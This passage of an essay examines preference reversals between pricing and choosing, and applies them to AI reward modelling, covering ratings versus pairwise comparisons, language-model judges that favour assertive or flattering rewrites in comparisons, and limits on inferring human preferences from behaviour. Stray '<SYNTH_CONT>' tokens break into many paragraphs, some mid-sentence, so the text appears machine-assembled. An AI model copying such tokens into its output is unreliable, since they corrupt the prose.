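The study also shows no clear direction for the conflicts. According to the abstract, people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare answers. But in one of the paper's examples, the people who compared two answers favoured the denser one, while the raters penalised it for its density. Length doesn't explain the conflicts either, since the preferred and rejected answers in the comparisons had the same average length, and ratings did not rise with length.

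A later data set shows much closer agreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators read two answers, rate each on five-point scales, and then state which was better and by how much. Strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, which again suggests that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings do.

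However, this design encourages consistency. The annotators saw both answers while rating them and stated a preference immediately afterwards. The researchers also kept only the three most similar preferences for each task, and dropped the task if even those were far apart. Someone who wanted to find reversals would collect the ratings and preferences separately and keep the disagreements.

#### A consistent direction in AI judges

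The evidence of a direction is better when language models are the judges, as they now often are in place of people. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, first recorded which of two answers a judge favoured. They then rewrote the other answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the two, but in 9% when scoring them separately. All four models they tested showed this difference.

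One would expect this if style had more weight in comparisons than in scores, but coarse scores could also contribute. In a second data set, with answers matched for quality, the judges gave identical scores at least 84% of the time but declared a tie in at most 7% of comparisons. A small bonus for style could decide many comparisons without changing any scores, and a single reward can describe that. Showing a reversal would require scores that reliably favour the plainer answer.

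The results of another study of AI judges, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), look more like ties and noise than preference reversals. Two small OpenAI models scored pairs of answers almost equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. They still picked winners when comparing the answers directly, but for many questions the winner changed when they repeated the comparison.

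None of these results shows that people judging AI answers reverse their preferences as systematically as people judging gambles do. The human data come from designs poorly suited to testing this, and AI judges may not behave like people.

### Testing for reversals before pooling

An engineer could test for reversals with a modest amount of extra data by having people judge the same pairs of answers in both modes, and some pairs twice in the same mode. The sessions should be far enough apart that people don't remember their earlier judgments, and the side on which each answer appears should vary.

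She would first estimate the order in each mode separately, with a margin of error, and set aside pairs that are too close to call in either mode. Next, she would compare disagreement between modes with disagreement on repetition. Let $c$ be the probability that a person favours answer A when comparing, and $p$ the probability that she rates it higher, leaving out ties. If her judgments are independent, she contradicts herself on repetition with probability $2c(1-c)$ in the first mode and $2p(1-p)$ in the second. Across modes, the probability is $c(1-p)+p(1-c)$. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

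$$(c-p)^2.$$

If the modes are identical, even in noise, there is no excess disagreement. With the gambling figures of 74% and 34%, people would contradict themselves about 42% of the time within a mode and 58% of the time across modes, an excess of 16 percentage points. The same formula applies to different people drawn at random, with $c$ and $p$ as shares of the population, so it also works when separate groups do the rating and the comparing, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The repetition baseline can be high, since *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge? (2025)* reports that even qualified human annotators are often inconsistent, particularly on hard pairs.

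An excess can occur without a reversal. If $c$ is 95% and $p$ is 60%, the excess is about 12 points, even though both modes favour answer A and differ only in noise. The last step is therefore to find pairs where $c$ and $p$ are reliably on opposite sides of one half, and to check whether these conflicts have a consistent direction.

To identify a direction in the conflicts, the engineer needs to describe the answers independently of the judgments, such as by which is more assertive and which is more accurate. The labels "first answer" and "second answer" are too arbitrary for this. The engineer should also choose the description before looking at the conflicts, or test it on new pairs, because some feature will always seem to separate a given set of conflicts.

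The 500 pairs in the study by Bansal and colleagues contained about 71 conflicts. If the direction of each conflict were random, a split as uneven as 45 to 26 would occur only about 3% of the time. But without opposite majorities in the two response modes, even a very uneven split isn't enough to establish a real preference reversal, because noise in just one mode can produce such a split, as it can with bets.

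### Shared features and separate weights

If the conflicts are systematic, the engineer can use attribute reweighting, as contingent weighting does for bets. The reward model turns each answer into a set of features $\phi_j(x)$ that all modes share, and each mode $m$ gives them its own weights:

$$R_m(x) = \sum_j w_{m,j}\,\phi_j(x).$$

Suppose answer A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for assertiveness, and answer B scores 2 and 3. Accuracy has a weight of 1 in both modes, but assertiveness has a weight of 0.8 in comparisons and 0.2 in ratings. In comparisons, B wins 4.4 to 3.8. In ratings, A wins 3.2 to 2.6.

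In this model, ratings and comparisons both still train the features, so data from each mode improves predictions for the other. With these weights, the model predicts that the modes will disagree when A's lead in accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.8 times B's lead in assertiveness, and agree otherwise. The engineer can check this on pairs that she did not use for training. If the weights turn out to be the same for both modes, she can go back to one reward.

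Training on one kind of feedback and then the other is a rougher way to share features. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons. It scored 93.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. A model trained only on the comparisons scored 92.7%. The ratings evidently helped, but the final stage of training fitted the reward to comparisons, and the benchmark also consists of comparisons.

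Separate weights produce two rewards, but an engineer can train a system to maximise only one of them or a mixture. Bansal and colleagues found signs that this choice matters. They trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its comparisons, used each to pick the best of 64 answers, and had people judge the chosen answers against those from a stronger system.

| How people judged the answers | Gain from the ratings-trained model | Gain from the comparisons-trained model |
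|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are in win rate over a randomly picked answer. The model trained on comparisons had a clear advantage when people compared answers, but none when they rated them. The 0.7-point difference in the second row is too small to show that the order of the two models changed, and frequent ties in ratings may have shrunk the gains. Still, an engineer who tested only with comparisons would be much more confident about which model to use than one who tested with ratings.

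Each reward can predict its own response mode perfectly, so more accurate predictions won't settle which reward to maximise. An outside standard can sometimes settle it. Some of the tasks that Tripathi and colleagues used had formatting instructions that a program could check, so an engineer could prefer whichever mode agreed better with the program. A poem or personal advice may have no such check.

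Another option is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained people to follow one of two preference models when comparing behaviours. People's answers came close to whichever model they were taught. An engineer might likewise train annotators until their ratings and comparisons agreed, but would first have to decide which of the two should change.

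## Whether flexible models make the constructed-preference hypothesis untestable

Separate weights, combination rules, response scales and context terms can each reproduce a preference reversal. A sceptic may think this makes reversals too easy to explain, because a modeller who can add whatever term gives the L bet the higher price could equally have added one that gives it the lower price.

1. To explain typical reversals, a theory needs an option-by-mode interaction.
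2. If that interaction can take any form, it fits any order of the options in one mode together with any order in another.
3. Data do not test a hypothesis that would have fitted them whatever they had been.

The sceptic concludes that reversal experiments have never tested the constructed-preference hypothesis, however many reversals they produced.

The first premise follows from the proof about single-value models, except under unusual kinds of random error. The second holds because a model with a free number for every option in every mode can copy any set of responses. For the third, the psychologists Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit* that a close fit leaves out what a reader most needs to know: which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule them out, and whether they were ever likely.

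Roberts and Pashler knew of no lasting theory whose early support came only from good fits. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* accepts Kepler's case as good practice, because it was clear which observations his theory ruled out.

All three premises are sound, then, and what remains is whether the constructed-preference hypothesis really leaves the interaction unrestricted.

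### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim an advocate of constructed preferences can make is that people's ranking of the options sometimes depends on the response mode. This contradicts procedure invariance, which is easy to test because it rules out any systematic conflict between modes. Procedure invariance failed when experimenters tested it.

Researchers can also test the hypothesis with much smaller changes than a switch from choosing to pricing. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes experiments in which some people choose between two lotteries, while others face the same choice as one row in a list of choices. Procedure invariance implies that the safer lottery should be equally popular in both groups.

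The word "sometimes" makes the hypothesis harder to test on new kinds of options. If researchers look for reversals between, say, holiday packages and find none, the result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because reversals may still occur with other options.

A stronger claim is that the order depends on the mode in a specified way, for instance that payoffs count for more in pricing than in choosing. This rules out finding more nonstandard than standard reversals between H and L bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic could have found that pattern in 1971, and it would have refuted their explanation.

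Finally, someone might claim that each response mode can produce any preference order. This rules out cyclic choices within a mode, but no comparison between two modes can count against it, so the sceptic's argument succeeds only for this claim.

Mellers and colleagues made a similar complaint about the general contingent trade-off model, which lets each response mode have its own scales and combination rule. They point out that the model doesn't predict when the scales or the rule will change. Their change-of-process theory specifies the rule for each mode and keeps the scales the same across modes, an assumption they call scale convergence.

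It is less clear which claim Slovic makes. Besides anchoring on the prize and relying on the most important attribute, his list of ways to construct a preference includes discarding small differences, bringing in new attributes to support one option, and restructuring the problem until one option looks better in every respect. With a list this long, a researcher could probably find a strategy to fit any answer after the fact. Slovic and others expect people to anchor on the prize when pricing and to rely on the most important attribute when choosing, but there is no comparable rule for when people will bring in a new attribute. So the general hypothesis is closer to a research programme than to a theory, and its testable content is in the specific rules for pricing and choosing.

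Grether and Plott went too far in the other direction when they wrote that reversals suggest that no optimisation principles of any sort lie behind even simple choices. Prices and ratings each follow an orderly rule, and people give similar answers when they price the same bets repeatedly, so a preference can be constructed and still be quite predictable.

### How many orders a change of weights allows

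Contingent weighting is a good example of a flexible theory that forbids a lot. Suppose a bet's positions on the probability and payoff scales are fixed at $x_i$ and $y_i$, and that a response mode can change only the weight $w$ in

$$x_i + w\,y_i.$$

Two bets $i$ and $j$ tie when

$$w = \frac{x_i-x_j}{y_j-y_i}.$$

At most one weight satisfies this, so as $w$ rises, each pair of bets changes places at most once. Take three bets, with the logarithms of the probability and the prize as the scales:

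- the safe bet, a 90% chance of $10
- the middle bet, a 30% chance of $40
- the long bet, a 10% chance of $100

| Weight on the prize | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.79 | Safe, middle, long |
| 0.79 to 0.95 | Middle, safe, long |
| 0.95 to 1.20 | Middle, long, safe |
| Above 1.20 | Long, middle, safe |

Three bets have six possible orders, and the table is missing the two that put the middle bet last. The middle bet loses to the safe one only if the weight is below 0.79, and to the long one only if the weight is above 1.20, so no weight makes it lose to both. If people typically put the middle bet last in any response mode, that would refute this version of the theory.

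The restriction tightens quickly as options are added. Six options form 15 pairs, so the order can change at no more than 15 values of the weight, which gives at most 16 orders. Six options can be ordered in 720 ways, so the theory rules out at least 704 of them. With ten options, it permits at most 46 orders out of more than 3.6 million.

#### What happens if the scales are free

All of this depends on the scales. Suppose each mode can also have its own scale for money. Someone might value $40 only a little more than $10, but $100 far more, perhaps because she wants to buy something that costs $100. If the three prizes are worth 1, 1.5 and 12 to her, and she multiplies by the probability of winning, the safe bet is worth 0.9, the middle bet 0.45 and the long bet 1.2, so the middle bet now comes last.

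With free scales for both attributes, six bets can take any of the 720 orders, as long as each has a lower chance and a larger prize than the one before. To produce a particular order, give the bets any values $v_1,\dots,v_6$ that follow it. Then choose a large number $K$ and set

$$F(p_i) = -Ki, \qquad G(x_i) = v_i + Ki.$$

$F$ is higher for better probabilities, because these come earlier in the list. If $K$ is large enough, $G$ is higher for larger prizes. $F$ and $G$ add up to $v_i$, which was arbitrary. A modeller who gives up scale convergence can therefore explain any conflict among such bets.

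She can't do this for every set of options. If the six bets combine two probabilities with three prizes, then in many pairs one bet is better on one attribute and no worse on the other. People who prefer better chances and bigger prizes can therefore rank the six bets in only five ways. Free scales allow all five rankings, but fixed scales allow at most four. Which one they exclude depends on whether the step from the small prize to the middle one is longer than the step from the middle one to the large one. This is the interlocking condition again, and it explains why Mellers and colleagues needed a grid of bets to reject contingent weighting for ratings and prices.

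An experimenter who uses only H and L bets makes flexible theories look more flexible than they are. Reusing the same probabilities and prizes in different combinations takes little extra work and gives such theories many more chances to fail.

### Comparing a theory's fit with its flexibility

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 measuring how restrictive a theory is by the share of possible data sets it fits exactly. Six options can be ranked in 720 orders, so two response modes allow 720 × 720 = 518,400 pairs of orders.

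| Account of the two modes | Pairs of orders allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any order in either mode | 518,400 | 100% |
| One shared latent value, free for each option | 720 | 0.14% |
| Fixed scales, any weight in either mode | At most 256 | 0.05% |
| Fixed scales, payoffs weigh at least as much in pricing | At most 136 | 0.03% |

A theory that allows reversals can rule out more pairs than one that forbids them. This is because the shared latent value in the second row can be anything for each option, whereas the last two rows derive every value from the bet's probability and prize. A single-value model with those fixed scales would allow at most 16 pairs. Reweighting raises the number to 136 or 256, which is not a negligible increase but is still a tiny fraction of the pairs people could produce.

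Ruling out many results doesn't make a theory better if the theory is wrong. Selten also proposed subtracting the share of possible results that a theory allows from the share of actual results that it fits. Ignoring ties, a person who chooses between an H bet and an L bet and prices both can respond in four ways. In the 1990 gambling study, 45% of the responses were standard reversals, 4% were nonstandard reversals, and 51% were consistent.

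| Claim | Response patterns allowed | Responses in 1990 that fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and choices agree | 2 of 4 (50%) | 51% | 1 point |
| Payoffs weigh at least as much in pricing | 3 of 4 (75%) | 96% | 21 points |
| Any order in either mode | 4 of 4 (100%) | 100% | 0 points |

The any-order claim fits perfectly, but the fit doesn't support it. Procedure invariance gets hardly any more support, because about half of all random responses would also be consistent with it. The claim about payoffs gets the most support, although psychologists already knew the usual direction of the reversals in 1990.

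The measure is crude. It counts every slip as a failure, and it gives 20 points to the claim that everybody always makes a standard reversal, even though that claim is false for most responses.

#### Near misses and free parameters

A stricter problem with counting exact fits is that a theory may miss most data sets by very little. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form*, therefore measure how closely a model can approximate data that a computer has made up. The made-up data respect a few basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less. For each data set $f$, they compare the error of the best-fitting version of model $M$ with the error of a naive prediction, and average the results:

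$$r = \text{average of } \frac{d(M,f)}{d(\text{naive},f)}.$$

A model with a restrictiveness $r$ of zero can fit anything that obeys the basic rules. Completeness, a second number calculated from real data, is the share of the possible improvement over the naive prediction that the model achieves.

They applied both measures to cumulative prospect theory, in which people value money nonlinearly and distort probabilities. The data were the sums of money that people considered equal in value to each of 25 lotteries, and the naive prediction was the lottery's expected value.

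| Version of the theory | Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Curved money scale, simpler probability curve | 2 | 84% | 0.43 |
| Straight money scale, full probability curve | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| Curved money scale only | 1 | 18% | 0.81 |

The full version's 95% completeness is less impressive given that it also averages 71% on made-up data. The table also gives a reason not to judge flexibility by the number of parameters. Of the two versions with two parameters, the one that rules out more patterns also fits better.

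Someone could do the same for theories of reversals by generating prices and choices that are random except that they favor better chances and bigger prizes. I expect the grid designs to separate the theories much better than H and L bets do, for the reasons just given.

This treats a theory as a formula with free parameters, although researchers usually have views about their values. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) includes those views when measuring what a theory rules out. In the paper's lottery data, the formulas ruled out little conceivable behaviour, but the parameter values found in the literature ruled out most of what remained. Prospect theory with parameters drawn at random from those values kept 66% of the completeness it achieved when fitted. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory of risky choice, kept only 3%.

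Contingent weighting also becomes more testable when its exponents are fixed in advance. If a researcher specifies beforehand that the exponent on the prize is 0.8 in choosing and 1 in pricing, the model predicts a standard reversal for every pair of bets whose threshold lies between those numbers, and for no other pair. If the researcher says only that the exponents will differ, the model doesn't predict which pairs will reverse.

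#### Counting the orders a person needs

A theory can also gain flexibility by giving one person more preference orders. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider someone who chooses from every menu that can be formed from $N$ options. They ask how many preference orders are needed for each choice to be the best on its menu according to at least one of them.

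In Kalai and colleagues' first example, a diner picks chicken over steak, but picks steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. One preference order can't explain this, but two can, if the diner learns something about the kitchen from seeing frog's legs on the menu. With $N$ options, $N-1$ orders are enough to explain any behaviour, and as $N$ grows, the share of possible behaviours that need fewer falls towards zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that an explanation means less the more orders it uses.

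By this standard, a model with one preference order for choosing and another for pricing looks modest, but the number of orders is informative only if each mode contains many menus. If a researcher has just one ranking from each mode, two orders always fit the data, so the model is testable only if it restricts how the two orders are related.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that the number of preference orders isn't all that matters. Their explanation of the diner is appealing partly because it is easy to state when each order applies. Response modes share this advantage, because the experimenter chooses the question and nobody can reassign an awkward answer to another mode afterwards.

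### The same charge against stable values

The sceptic's argument applies equally to the rival view, that people have stable values and report them badly. Write the response to option $x$ in mode $m$ as

$$R_m(x) = v(x) + d_m(x),$$

where $v$ is the stable value and $d_m$ is the distortion. For any responses and any $v$ whatsoever, setting $d_m(x) = R_m(x) - v(x)$ gives a perfect fit. If the distortion can vary freely by option and mode, then no response can reveal anything about the value, let alone show that there isn't one.

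A defender of stable values can restrict the distortion, just as a defender of construction can restrict the weights. But the two views may then fit the same data equally well. Take the earlier example of a person whose exponent on the prize is 0.8 in choosing and 1 in pricing, which makes her choose the 28/36 chance of $10 but price the 3/36 chance of $100 higher. Here are four ways to interpret her reversal:

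| Interpretation | Exponent in her stable value | Error in choosing | Error in pricing | Better bet for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices are accurate | 0.8 | None | Prize counts 0.2 too much | H bet |
| Prices are accurate | 1 | Prize counts 0.2 too little | None | L bet |
| Neither is accurate | 0.9 | Prize counts 0.1 too little | Prize counts 0.1 too much | H bet |
| She has no value until someone asks | None | None | None | Neither |

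All four interpretations predict the same choices and the same order of prices for every pair of bets, so such data cannot favour one over another. Expression theory is a published version of the first interpretation. A researcher needs other evidence to find out whether people already had a value for a bet before they were asked about it.

#### Separating what people want from how they plan

A result from AI research makes the problem more general. Some engineers hope to build systems that infer what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her rationality, mistakes and biases. Her behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$.

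For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching for longer can't rule out any reward function, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation the model covers.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. This favours some absurd explanations:

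- The person wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly *ir*rational, and does exactly what she most wants to avoid.

Each of these can be written as a program barely longer than the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation needs extra information, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If we reverse the reward function in a sensible explanation and also make the planner pursue the opposite of its reward, we get an absurd explanation that produces the same behaviour with a program of about the same length.

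The argument about program length is less secure than the basic proof, because length depends on the programming language and the case that sensible explanations are long is mostly informal. The result also assumes that the planner could be almost anything, so it doesn't rule out learning what people want once we know something about how they make mistakes.

That knowledge can't come from behaviour alone, so Armstrong and Mindermann say we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about who is being irrational. One such assumption is that choices are accurate and prices are biased. Another is that someone who reverses her preferences wants anything at all, since her behaviour is also consistent with wanting nothing.

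### The discovered preference hypothesis

Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether in 1979 to eliminate reversals, later proposed a version of the stable-value view with more empirical content. According to his discovered preference hypothesis of 1996, people have coherent preferences but may not know at first which actions satisfy them, and they find out through practice, feedback and incentives. Their early answers can be impulsive and inconsistent, but with experience they should stop making systematic reversals.

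This hypothesis rules out a large surplus of standard reversals among people who have learned enough, which the general stable-value view allows. But unless someone specifies in advance how much practice is enough, a defender can respond to a surplus that persists after ten rounds by asking for twenty, and the hypothesis is no easier to refute than the any-order claim.

In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden examined whether the discovered preference hypothesis could protect expected utility theory from experiments that seemed to contradict it. They asked which features of an experiment would keep people from discovering their preferences if the hypothesis were true, and how to control for those features. They argued for designs in which each person faces a single real task. Such experiments had found the same violations of the independence axiom as other experiments,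 so the three economists concluded that the hypothesis was no reason to doubt those violations. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that one task gives people little chance to learn, which again raises the question of how much learning is enough.

Varying the kind of experience as well as the amount may be a better test of the hypothesis. If practice uncovers an existing preference, similar people should arrive at the same preference order after different kinds of suitable practice. If practice shapes the preference, the order they arrive at may depend on the kind of practice.

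### Evidence that could separate the two views

#### Reversals predicted in advance

Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their first pairs of bets to produce a reversal they expected from their earlier work. Before running their experiments, Tversky and his colleagues predicted reversals between delayed payments, and fewer reversals for prizes other than money.

In a study that Slovic reviews, Irwin and colleagues (1993) predicted how people would choose between and price two goods, an improvement in air quality and a better computer. They expected people to choose the cleaner air, because there are stronger and nobler reasons for it, but to put a higher price on the computer upgrade, because everyone knows that better computers cost more. In 41% of cases, people did both.

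These successes answer the charge that the hypothesis fits everything, but they would be more convincing if the rules behind them were more exact. Scale compatibility, for example, has no independent measure. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, compares it to a car's turn signal, where moving the lever left is obviously a more compatible way to signal a left turn than moving it right. But the study of air quality needed looser ideas about noble reasons and familiar prices, and Kahneman and Ritov, who also predicted reversals for environmental programmes, found a somewhat different pattern.

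But successful predictions don't settle which view is correct. A defender of stable values can use scale compatibility to explain how people distort their values when they answer in dollars, and would then predict the same reversals. Slovic objects that expression theory can accommodate reversals but doesn't predict the variety of compatibility effects researchers have found. That is a good reason to prefer theories based on compatibility, but not in itself a reason to think people have no stable values.

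#### How people work out their answers

Process tracing looks at what people do before they answer. Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record how long people looked at payoffs and probabilities. Besides a difference in attention, they found that people took much less time to choose than to price or rate, searched the information in a different pattern, and often compared the two bets directly. When pricing or rating, people often started from some number and adjusted it. According to Slovic, compatibility seemed to guide where they started, with prices starting from payoffs and ratings from probabilities.

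The starting points were strongly correlated with how often people reversed their preferences. In a further experiment, changing the starting point significantly reduced reversals between prices and ratings. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it suggests that the starting points partly cause the reversals.

People evidently construct their answers, but this does not show that they construct their preferences. Even a person with perfectly stable tastes would have to work out what a 28/36 chance of $10 is worth to her, because nobody keeps a price for it in memory. The question is whether her calculations in different response modes are all estimates of the same value. Process tracing shows that people use different procedures and that arbitrary starting points can influence the result, but a defender of stable values can describe these as different sources of error in estimating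 that value.

Someone who defends stable values still has to say what the stable value is and why people's answers miss it in the way they do. If she can do so only by working backwards from those answers, the stable value adds nothing to what the procedures already explain.

#### Practice, information and markets

Practice has had mixed effects on preference reversals. Braga reports that in Harold Lindman's 1971 experiment, average prices moved closer to choices by the sixth round. In 1982, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel had participants answer all the questions twice and play one of their decisions for real in between. Participants made somewhat fewer reversals the second time, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant. Robert Reilly told some people the expected value of each bet, which significantly reduced reversals, although they remained common.

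Markets don't always remove reversals either. In 1986, Knez and Smith still found them when participants could trade bets, but the later researchers who penalised inconsistency harshly did not.

Defenders of discovered preferences would expect this pattern, since stronger training should have stronger effects. Slovic's side can reply that harsh penalties teach people to be consistent whether or not they have preferences to discover. Someone who keeps losing money because her prices contradict her choices can stop the losses by changing either.

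The auctions that Braga and Starmer ran in 2001 are more helpful, because the surplus of standard reversals depended on which asking price set the market price and not on the amount of practice. If people had been discovering what the bets were worth to them, the rule for setting the market price should have made little difference. Unequal opportunities to learn would not explain the result, because far more people sold their bets in the auction with the high market price, and the reversals persisted there.

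A further test would be to check whether people also become more consistent about new bets and in response modes they haven't practised. They should if they have discovered what they want. If they have only learned to keep certain prices in line with certain choices, the improvement should be limited to those bets.

#### Which answer people stand by

A person who sees that her answers conflict might recognise one of them as a mistake. If most people, on reflection, kept their choices and withdrew their prices, that would be evidence for a stable value that prices distort. If they could just as easily keep either answer, depending on how the conflict was discussed with them, that would be evidence that preferences are constructed.

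The experimenter persuaded most of the men interviewed in 1971 to change an answer, but we can't tell whether his arguments revealed a preference they already had or helped to create one.

The same doubt affects research on another inconsistency, the Allais paradox, in which many people make a pair of choices that violates the independence axiom. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people's judgments of their own rationality depend on their history and on how someone presents the issue. That makes it harder to use those judgments to identify what people really want.

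An experimenter could look for this dependence directly. She would show people both of their answers without saying that either is wrong, and randomly vary whether they reconsider the choice or the prices first. Another group would hear good arguments for each side in a random order. If about the same share of people settled on the H bet in every condition, this would be evidence of a value that doesn't depend on how people reach it. If the share depended on which argument people heard last, reflection would look like one more influence on a preference that was still forming.

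But stable answers wouldn't prove that values are stable, because deciding which answer to keep is also a response mode. It resembles choosing, so it may favour the same options. A defender of stable values would need to show that people rank the options in the same order after several kinds of reflection, including some in which they give numbers.

Slovic thinks reflection can improve a preference, though he doesn't expect it to uncover a hidden value. He and two colleagues proposed that researchers who survey people about the value of the environment should act as architects helping to build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists digging one up. People would consider each goal separately and then combine them by an explicit procedure. On this view, several conclusions might be equally legitimate if a person has thought each one through. The philosopher Douglas MacLean drew a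 less comfortable conclusion for medicine, that if patients form their preferences while a physician informs them and asks what they want, the physician is helping to create the wishes she is supposed to respect.
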